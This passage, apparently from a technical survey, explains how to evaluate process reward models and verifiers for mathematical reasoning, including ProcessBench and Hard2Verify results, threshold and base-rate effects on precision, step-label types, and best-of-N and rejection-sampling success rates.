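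On ProcessBench, the bias seems to grow with the difficulty of the problems. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collect, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct correctly judges 96.9% of right solutions and 49.8% of faulty ones on GSM8K's grade-school problems. On Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, it correctly judges 96.3% and 19.0%, for a balanced F1 (the harmonic mean of the two accuracies) of 31.7%. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a balanced F1 of 7.7% on Omni-MATH for the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd-PRM. An F1 that low requires one of the two accuracies to be between 4.0% and 7.7%, and could result, for example, from 95.0% on right solutions and 4.0% on faulty ones.

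But these ProcessBench figures exaggerate the bias, because the verifier has to identify the first wrong step and gets no credit for rejecting a faulty solution at a different step. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a PRM that could not see the later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Most of its failures were therefore not cases of accepting a faulty solution.

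Some PRMs do about equally badly on correct and faulty solutions. Llemma-PRM800K-7B is right on 31.5% of correct Omni-MATH solutions and 35.4% of faulty ones. A PRM accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, so wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject a correct solution.

Hard2Verify gives more direct evidence, because one of its tasks is to judge every step. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians graded the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions kept. They counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 58% of the steps are right. The response-level results imply that 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) are right throughout.

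Of the 29 verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best on steps, with a TPR of 94.4% and a TNR of 78.7%. Among the language models prompted to act as verifiers, weaker ones have a slightly higher TPR and a much lower TNR. GPT-4.1 accepts 85.9% of wrong steps, but a developer who looked only at its TPR of 98.2% would think it an excellent verifier. On whole solutions, it accepts 41 of the 42 right ones and 126 of the 158 faulty ones, so its precision is 25%, while 21% of all the solutions are right.

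The PRMs in the same test are also weak at finding errors, but they don't all have a high TPR. At the threshold Pandit and colleagues chose, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 51.6% of right steps and 74.5% of wrong ones, so its acceptance is evidence that a step is wrong.

Balanced F1 can mislead when a verifier is this lopsided. Flipping a coin for each step gives a TPR, a TNR and a balanced F1 of 50%, while GPT-4.1 has a balanced F1 of 24.7%. Yet GPT-4.1's verdicts are more informative than the coin's, because it accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. Balanced accuracy captures this better, at 56.2% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for the coin. Balanced F1 is low when a verifier does badly on either class, which can result from a badly placed threshold as well as from an inability to tell right from wrong.

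### Thresholds and strictness

Raising the threshold makes a verifier reject more examples, both right and wrong, so TPR and FPR both fall. The choice of threshold can change a benchmark result considerably. Pandit and colleagues tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 solutions from Hard2Verify itself, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the best combined balanced F1 over three tasks. Even with its tuned threshold, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 77.9% of wrong steps.

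A threshold of 0.5 can bias a PRM towards accepting steps even when nothing went wrong in training. Suppose a PRM is trained on PRM800K and its scores are perfectly accurate probabilities on that data. Since 73.1% of the steps are right, the prior odds that a step is right are 2.7 to 1. A step therefore scores below 0.5 only if its features are more than 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones, so the PRM accepts many steps that resemble wrong steps more than right ones. This threshold gives the highest accuracy on PRM800K, but it accepts too many wrong steps on a dataset where they make up a larger share.

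If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct the scores without retraining. For example, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a step is right. To correct it, the developer divides these odds by the old base-rate odds of 2.7 and multiplies by the new ones. If 30% of steps in the new set are right, the new base-rate odds are 0.3/0.7, and the corrected odds are 0.63 to 1. This gives a score of 0.39, so the PRM should now reject the step if the threshold is 0.5.

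Agrawal and colleagues argue that the loss function makes the problem worse, because cross-entropy treats each step separately. Their method, PRISM, trains the process reward model on pairs of right and wrong next steps that follow the same prefix, using the same loss as reward models that score whole responses. Many of the wrong steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. On PRMBench, PRISM cut the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 69.3% to 47.1%, but also lowered its true positive rate from 95.4% to 87.3%.

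A stricter threshold might have achieved part of this without new training, but Agrawal and colleagues also plot the two error rates over a range of thresholds and find a better trade-off for PRISM. When they trained the PRM on the same right and wrong steps, the FPR was 67.3% with steps taken singly and 61.8% with steps taken in pairs, so the loss seems to have a modest effect. Precision improved only from 89.4% to 91.9%, because PRMBench has few wrong steps to accept. With the same error rates on a set where 30% of steps are right, precision would have risen from 37% to 44%.

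Generative verifiers write out a verdict, so there is no score to put a threshold on. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for a substitute for the threshold. They define *strictness* as a verifier's overall tendency to reject steps. They start with faulty solutions that a verifier sometimes catches and sometimes accepts when it judges them repeatedly. They record the model's internal state just before it writes its assessment of the wrong step, then subtract the average state before an acceptance from the average state before a rejection. Adding this difference to the internal state at every paragraph break makes the verifier stricter.

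On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the first adjustment cut by up to a third the number of faulty solutions that Qwen3-8B accepted as fully right. A second adjustment, derived from right solutions, makes the verifier more lenient, and it cut wrongful rejections by up to 56.5%. Like moving a threshold, applying either adjustment to every solution improves accuracy on one kind of solution but lowers it on the other.

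To avoid the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate from the verifier's internal state whether a solution is right, and they use the estimate to decide whether to make the verifier stricter, more lenient or neither. They change the internal state only where it doesn't already point in the chosen direction. On Hard2Verify, the accuracy of the verifier FARE-20B rose from 28.5% to 37.3% on faulty solutions and from 76.2% to 81.0% on right ones, while changing the threshold could not have raised both.

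Asking for strictness in the prompt works less well, and it can raise one measure while lowering another. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a more critical prompt on GSM8K, its accuracy on faulty solutions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, but its accuracy on correct ones fell from 96.4% to 76.7%. Balanced F1 rose from 30.2% to 34.5%, while the simple average of the two accuracies fell from 57% to 49%. If nine in ten solutions were correct, overall accuracy would fall from 89% to 71%.

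Majority voting over several runs doesn't remove the bias either. With eight runs of Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify, accuracy on correct solutions rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, but accuracy on faulty ones rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting averages out random mistakes, and most acceptances of faulty solutions are probably not random.

### Balanced test sets and precision in use

A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong items is attractive because accuracy on it equals balanced accuracy. A model that accepts everything therefore scores 50%, and developers can compare results from several such sets without adjusting for different base rates. A balanced set also makes better use of a labelling budget. In a sample of 1,000 steps where 5% are wrong, the tester has only 50 wrong steps from which to estimate the true negative rate (TNR). If the true value is 50%, the estimate has a standard error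 of about 7 percentage points. A balanced sample of the same size has 500 wrong steps, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

Precision measured on a balanced set matches the precision that a developer will see in use only if half of the outputs there are right. The base rate in use varies with the problem, and pooling easy and hard problems hides this variation. Suppose the verifier from the worked example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, judges 1,000 outputs for easy problems, 80% of them right, and 1,000 for hard problems, 5% of them right. It accepts 765 right outputs and 230 wrong ones, so the pooled precision is 77%. The precision is 95% on the easy problems but 19% on the hard ones, where the developer presumably needs the most help.

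The base rate also depends on the policy. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions in Hard2Verify (6%) are right throughout, against 21% for the whole set. The base rate changes over the course of a solution too. All three generators in Hard2Verify tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, and later steps that rest on an error count as wrong. If the error rates are the same throughout, an acceptance early in a solution is therefore more likely to be correct than one near the end.

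A test report should therefore give TPR and FPR separately, with the threshold that produced them, and then precision at the base rate of the intended use. Reporting only a combined figure throws away the information that a reader needs to work out precision for another base rate. For three verifiers in Hard2Verify, the step-level rates give:

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Precision, 90% right | Precision, 58% right | Precision, 20% right |
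|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 98% | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 94% | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 77.9% | 91% | 61% | 22% |

When 90% of steps are right, the best and worst of the three models are 7 points apart, and a developer might reasonably choose the cheapest. When 20% are right, a step that GPT-5 accepts is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and acceptance by the PRM is almost no evidence that a step is right.

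Estimating the base rate requires a labelled sample of the policy's outputs, preferably with separate estimates for easy and hard problems and for early and late steps. If there are too few labels for that, reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates is still more useful than reporting it on the test set alone.

The calculation also assumes that TPR and FPR are the same in the new setting as in the test, which may not be true. As a verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Verifiers caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger generators. Changing the policy can therefore shift the base rate, TPR and FPR at the same time.

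## Judging single steps and judging whole answers

A process reward model (PRM) that judges single steps well can still judge whole solutions poorly, and the reverse also happens. This is partly because a solution has many steps, so small error rates on each step add up. "Step label" can also mean several things, and a PRM learns to predict whichever kind its developers trained it on.

### What a step label records

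The most direct way to label a step is to judge the step itself. People did this for PRM800K, but a language model can do it more cheaply. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check 860,000 solutions paragraph by paragraph, stopping at the first error in each.

Some labels give only the position of the first error, so annotators don't have to classify the later steps, whose correctness is often a matter of opinion. For example, if a solution sets x to 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but rests on a false premise.

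A developer can assign *Monte Carlo labels* without anyone reading the step. The developer takes the prefix that ends with the step, has a language model complete it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions. Their soft label is the fraction of completions that reach that answer, and their hard label is "right" if at least one does.

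The three kinds of label can disagree about the cookie problem, where the second step gives 8 × 12 as 98. A person would mark this step as wrong, and it is the first error. But suppose three of eight completions still end at 6, because the model corrects the mistake or rounds 98/16 = 6.125 down. The soft label is then 0.375 and the hard label is "right". Monte Carlo labels measure one particular model's chances of reaching the right answer from a prefix, not whether the prefix's last step is correct.

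These labels are also noisy. A hard label marks a step "wrong" only if all eight completions fail, which happens with probability $(1-q)^8$ if each succeeds with probability $q$. After a correct step in a very hard problem, $q$ might be 0.1, and the hard label would be "wrong" 43% of the time. After a mistake that the model repairs one time in five, the hard label would be "right" 83% of the time. Soft labels avoid this cut-off, but with eight completions their standard error can be as high as 18 percentage points.

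When Zhang and colleagues required more completions to succeed for a "right" label, the resulting PRMs got worse at both selecting solutions and finding errors. They got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's verdicts located the error in the same place, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on the language model's verdicts for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

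### From step scores to one answer score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. For a solution with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the common rules are

$$
\text{last} = r_T, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_t r_t, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t
$$

Take a four-step solution with scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, so that the second step looks doubtful. With a threshold of 0.5, the last score and the mean would accept this solution, while the minimum and the product would reject it. The rules also disagree about whether it is better than a ten-step solution whose steps all score 0.85:

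| | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one doubtful | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Ten steps, all scoring 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Solution chosen | Four-step | Ten-step | Four-step | Ten-step |

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, and here the effect is large enough to outweigh the doubtful step. The last score reflects that step only if the PRM took it into account when scoring the end. A single error has little effect on the mean in a long solution. With 20 steps, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0 lowers the mean by only 0.045.

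How step scores should be combined depends on how the PRM's training data was labeled. Multiplying them makes sense when each score gives the probability that a step is right, given that all earlier steps are right. But when a PRM is trained on Monte Carlo labels, each score estimates whether the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for such PRMs.

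Their detailed results support this only in part. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged the accuracy of the selected answers over seven maths tests. For a PRM that they trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, the last score did best, at 65.4% against 64.3% for the product. But for three older PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, either the minimum or the product did best. The choice of rule can also change which PRM scores higher. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd beats one trained on PRM800K when the last score is used (65.4% to 64.7%) but loses to it when the minimum is used (64.9% to 65.6%).

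### How step errors add up

Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and a solution passes only if every step does. If the errors are independent, a correct ten-step solution passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For 90% of such solutions to pass, the PRM could reject only about 1% of correct steps.

A PRM's errors may not be independent, so the same step-level error rate can produce very different results on whole solutions. For example, a PRM that handles unusual notation poorly might reject every step of a solution that uses it. If a PRM wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, and all these rejections fell in solutions where it rejected every step, 95% of correct ten-step solutions would pass. If no solution had more than one wrongful rejection, only 50% would pass.

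Locating the first error also takes a run of correct decisions, because the PRM has to accept every earlier step and then reject the wrong one. If it rejects 5% of correct steps and 80% of wrong ones, it locates an error at step 4 with probability $0.95^3 \times 0.8$, or 69%, and an error at step 9 with probability 53%.

### Tests of step judgement

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this ability. It has 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divided every solution into steps of similar size. Half the solutions in each group have the right final answer. A verifier must give the exact position of the first error or report that there is none, and it is scored by the harmonic-mean F1.

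Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics located the errors using reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, so ProcessBench probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Even among the remaining faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%.

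In the original tests, the best PRM had an average F1 of 56.5%, while o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to find errors, reached 87.9%. PRMs have since improved. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists an F1 of 80.5% for GenPRM-7B, a PRM that writes out its reasoning, using a majority vote over eight judgements.

Longer solutions only partly explain why PRMs do worse on harder problems. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on hard Monte Carlo labels accepted 90.2% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, but only 28.0% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7. If its errors were independent across steps, it wrongly rejected about 2% of correct steps on GSM8K and about 14% on OlympiadBench. At the GSM8K rate, it would have accepted about 84% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions.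 It must therefore have judged single steps much less accurately on the harder problems, perhaps because correct steps there so often get a "wrong" Monte Carlo label.

ProcessBench results also depend on a threshold when a PRM outputs numerical scores. For two Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 fell from 70.8% on GSM8K to 21.0% on Omni-MATH. Some of that fall may come from using a threshold that suited grade-school problems but not olympiad ones.

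A PRM can do well on ProcessBench without detecting steps that are redundant but not wrong. *PRMBench* (2025) adds a category for these steps, called simplicity. Its soundness category breaks results down by type of error, and a third category, sensitivity, covers details such as critical conditions, implicit requirements and misleading information. The categories can help a developer judge which weaknesses matter for a given use. For example, missing a redundant step wastes computation, but a wrong answer can get through if the PRM overlooks a violated condition.

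For agents that use tools, a step is an action, such as running a search or editing a file. A step-level test can give the reward model the task, the available tools, the history so far and two possible next actions, one right and one plausible but wrong. It then counts how often the right action scores higher. The history matters because the same action can be right at one point and wrong at another. Liu and colleagues recommend that reward models for agents also use tool feedback and logs from the environment, and they note that the quality of an action may depend on whether later actions can correct a mistake. For example, an agent can easily recover from a wasted search but may not be able to restore a deleted file.

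### Right answers with wrong steps

Best-of-N tests count a selected solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

This can put a PRM that judges steps well at a disadvantage. Suppose one of eight candidates reaches the right answer through bad reasoning and the other seven reach wrong answers. A PRM that has learned to judge the final answer picks that candidate and gets credit. A PRM that judges steps perfectly finds errors in all eight and may pick any of them. The disadvantage disappears when at least one candidate is correct at every step, so it should matter most on problems that are hard for the policy.

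To see how PRMs handle such solutions, Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 521 in ProcessBench that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in about 4% of them, the PRM trained on PRM800K in about 33%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM they developed, in about 66% (averages weighted by the number of solutions).

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on labels from four sources and tested the resulting PRMs on both tasks, using the product of the step scores for best-of-8:

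| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Human verdicts (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd comes last on both tasks, but the other three rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. The best-of-8 differences are small, and all four PRMs did worse than choosing the most common answer, which gave 66.2%. The human labels also cover fewer solutions and only MATH problems. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. Using a language model's verdicts instead of Monte Carlo labels raised F1 by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only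 at best-of-8 would have chosen the PRM that was worse at finding errors.

The step scores offer further evidence that some PRMs mainly judge the final answer. Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of the candidate solutions. When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score has the most influence, so the final step often largely determines which solution is selected. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers optimizing PRMs for best-of-N results, but they didn't test this explanation. Monte Carlo labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning, because a PRM that predicts whether the final answer will be right should give its lowest score when a wrong answer appears.

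Step judgement can improve without making selection worse. Zhang and colleagues trained their final 7-billion-parameter PRM on solutions for which the two kinds of label agreed. It scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5% on ProcessBench, higher than all four PRMs in the table on both tasks.

### How closely the two abilities go together

Liu and colleagues compared six PRMs' ProcessBench scores with how well the PRMs guided two policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used each PRM in best-of-8, beam search with four prefixes, and Monte Carlo tree search with four simulated paths. One policy was a Mistral model trained for maths, with accuracies between 40% and 54%, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with accuracies between 76% and 83%.

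Calculated from the survey's published scores, the Spearman correlations (a rank correlation with the same −1 to 1 scale as Kendall's tau) between ProcessBench and final-answer accuracy are:

| Use of the scores | Mistral policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Tree search | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Beam search | 0.54 | 0.83 |

All six correlations are positive, so PRMs that are better at finding errors tend to be better guides. But six PRMs are too few to say how strong the relationship is. With six, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two do. Four of the PRMs also build on Qwen2.5 models, so they are not independent examples. Many of the differences in accuracy are small, too. An accuracy of 81% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the six best-of-8 results for the Qwen policy all lie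 between 77.2% and 82.8%. For the PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the survey gives a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench and best-of-N.

Even with a strong correlation, a developer could still choose the wrong PRM. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 47.2% on the survey's ProcessBench test, 30 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but it came first in four of the six tests in use. With the Mistral policy and beam search, its accuracy was 53.2%, against 49.0% for the Qwen PRM. The best choice also varied with the policy. The PRM trained on PRM800K ranked second of six in best-of-8 with the Qwen policy but fourth with the Mistral policy.

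A PRM can fail ProcessBench and still select well because selection doesn't use a threshold. If a PRM gives every step of a right solution 0.4 and every step of an equally long wrong one 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 rejects both, but best-of-N picks the right one under any of the four rules. A low score anywhere in a faulty solution may also be enough to stop best-of-N from choosing it, even if the PRM doesn't locate the error exactly.

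Selection can also improve while step judgement stays about the same. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained PRMs on maths problems with images, using Monte Carlo labels from 16 completions per prefix. A standard PRM learns to predict the share that succeed. Their version, BetaPRM, also estimates how reliable its prediction is. It outputs a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual step score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the model is more certain. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

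$$
\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}
$$

A step with a score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 63. BetaPRM is trained to give a high probability to the number of successes observed among the 16 completions. To select a solution, it scores each answer by taking the mean of the step scores and subtracting a penalty for the share of steps whose standard deviation is above a set limit.

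Li and colleagues compared BetaPRM with a standard PRM on four base models. For best-of-16, both versions chose from the same candidates on four benchmarks. For step judgement, the researchers used VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for every step:

| Base model | Step F1, standard PRM | Step F1, BetaPRM | Gain in best-of-16 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 61.90% | 61.90% | 1.29 |
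| InternVL3-8B | 60.69% | 61.85% | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.54% | 60.97% | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.23% | 62.91% | 2.66 |

The largest gain in selection came with the only fall in step F1. Some of that gain probably comes from the uncertainty penalty, which selection uses along with $\mu$. When Li and colleagues removed a training term that mainly improves the uncertainty estimates, best-of-16 accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B fell by 1.02 points on average. The step test uses only $\mu$, so it can't detect improvements in those estimates.

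Outcome reward models (ORMs) can also learn something about steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched human step labels surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues later tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, on ProcessBench by cutting each solution off after every step and scoring each truncated version separately. It had a higher F1 (38.9%) than seven of the ten smaller PRMs in the comparison, though its size probably helped.

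Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is the same size, scored 78.3%, twice as high. The two were nevertheless almost equally good at selecting solutions. On best-of-8, the PRM scored 69.3% and the ORM 68.9% with the 7B Qwen2.5-Math model as the policy. With the 72B model, the PRM scored 70.7% and the ORM 70.8%. On best-of-64 with the smaller policy and a slightly different set of tests, the ORM scored 60.5% and the PRM 59.2%.

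A developer can also derive step scores from an ORM by splitting its reward for the whole response into contributions from each step. In results that Liu and colleagues reprint, a PRM built this way had the highest average best-of-N accuracy of seven reward models, at 50.4%. But the two PRMs of this type that Zhang and colleagues tested had the lowest best-of-8 accuracies in their comparison and an F1 of about 31% on ProcessBench.

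Locating errors precisely still seems to require good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels. The strongest PRM in that comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, had additional large-scale step supervision.

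## Choosing among finished outputs

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N finished outputs. Of the ways to use a reward model's scores, it is the closest to what ranking tests measure. Accept-or-reject sampling instead returns an output that a verifier accepted. Both methods can only choose among outputs the policy has already written, so their success depends first on how often the policy is right.

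### Coverage, the upper limit

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of N outputs is right. If each output is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all N are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$
\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N
$$

With $p = 0.2$, coverage is 20% for one sample, 59% for four, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. No method that returns one of the samples can succeed more often than this.

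The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average $p$ for a whole test set can greatly overestimate coverage. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, even with repeated sampling.

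If a reward model ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, best-of-N returns a correct output whenever the samples contain one. If quality is a matter of degree, a perfect ranking returns the best of the N samples. Perfect pairwise accuracy on the policy's own outputs is therefore optimal for best-of-N, regardless of the gaps between scores. When the test outputs come from the same policy, a reward model's high accuracy can mislead a developer about best-of-N only because it is below 100%, and the harm depends on which outputs the model still misranks.

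Selection accuracy can fall far short of coverage. As the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct grows, coverage on MATH reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common answer, stays near 43%.

### Accepting or rejecting each output

Consider a verifier that accepts or rejects each of N outputs. The developer picks one of the accepted outputs at random, or returns nothing if the verifier rejects them all, which counts as a failure. Two probabilities describe a single sample:

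$$
a = \text{TPR}\cdot p, \qquad s = a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)
$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the output is right and the verifier accepts it, and $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. The verifier accepts at least one of the N outputs with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. An accepted output is right with probability $a/s$, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. The success rate is the product of the two:

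$$
\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)
$$

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches $a/s$. With $p = 0.2$, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, $a$ is 0.18 and $s$ is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

| Samples | Coverage | Success with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% |

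Drawing more samples cannot raise the success rate above 69%, because new samples add accepted wrong outputs and accepted right ones in the same proportion. This ceiling is a precision (the share of accepted outputs that are right), so it is lower on harder problems (16% when $p = 0.02$), and halving the FPR would raise it to 82%. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a policy that is right half the time and a verifier that scores outputs 0 or 1, rejecting more wrong outputs raises the success rate of best-of-N for any N of two or more.

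With a single sample, the verifier lowers success from 20% to 18%, because it sometimes rejects a correct output and there is no other to return. Iyengar found a larger loss with a software agent that writes patches for reported bugs. When the agent had one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates success from a small labelled sample, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

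Instead of fixing N, a developer can keep sampling until the verifier accepts an output. This takes $1/s$ samples on average and succeeds with probability $a/s$. In the example, the developer reaches the 69% ceiling with an average of 3.8 samples, whereas a fixed batch of four gives 48%. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak assumptions, this method is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average compute. However, the developer can't set the number of samples directly, and it is hard to generate outputs in parallel because each one is drawn only if the verifier rejects the last.

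The gain from resampling can also be written in terms of Youden's index, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a formula for how far resampling falls short of the best possible policy. When that policy is always right, their result rearranges to

$$
\text{success} = p + \frac{p\,(1-p)\,J}{s}
$$

A verifier with $J = 0$ adds nothing to the policy's own success rate. But $J$ does not determine the gain, because $s$ depends on the error rates too. These three verifiers all have a $J$ of 0.8, and therefore a balanced accuracy of 90%, but they perform very differently when $p = 0.2$:

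| TPR | FPR | Success when resampling until acceptance | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 100% | 6.3 |

The strictest verifier works best if generating samples takes little compute. It wrongly rejects one correct output in five, but these rejections only require more samples, while a wrong acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer.

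Mukherjee and colleagues also study selection with a limit on how far the chosen outputs may depart from the policy's usual ones. Resampling until acceptance makes each acceptable output $1/s$ times as likely as before, or 3.8 times in the worked example, which can break a tight limit. They propose a method that stays within the limit by sometimes returning an output that the verifier rejected. They measure how far each method falls short of the best policy that the limit allows. As a tight limit is loosened, that policy at first improves faster than sampling with an imperfect verifier can, so the shortfall grows. The shortfall may then shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally it levels off. In their tests, methods based on rejection sampling worked better under tight limits, and best-of-N worked better under loose ones.

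Taking a majority vote among several verifiers raises the ceiling only if it reduces the ratio of FPR to TPR, and it can increase that ratio if most verifiers make the same mistake. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Going from one judge call to a majority vote of nine calls, with a judge drawn at random for each call, raised the pooled FPR from 50.7% to 53.4% and the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, and overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the FPR by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points at N = 64.

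The error rates also change with the policy. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The FPR rose from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B to 31% for programs by GPT-4o, and across 17 models the rank correlation between FPR and the policy's accuracy was 0.97. Stronger policies seem to make the kind of mistakes that simple tests miss.

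Reward models with numerical scores showed a different pattern. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. But when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each policy so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. The stronger policy's answers, both right and wrong, mostly received higher scores. This shift doesn't affect best-of-N with a single policy, but a threshold chosen for one policy may be too lenient for another.

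### Why the top of the score range matters most

Best-of-N returns only the output with the highest score, whereas AUROC weights every pair of right and wrong outputs equally. Two verifiers with the same AUROC can therefore select very differently. Take a problem with $p = 0.5$ and two verifiers that each make one kind of mistake:

- The first places 10% of right outputs below all the wrong ones and the rest above them.
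- The second places 10% of wrong outputs above all the right ones and the rest below them.

In both cases, a randomly drawn correct output scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

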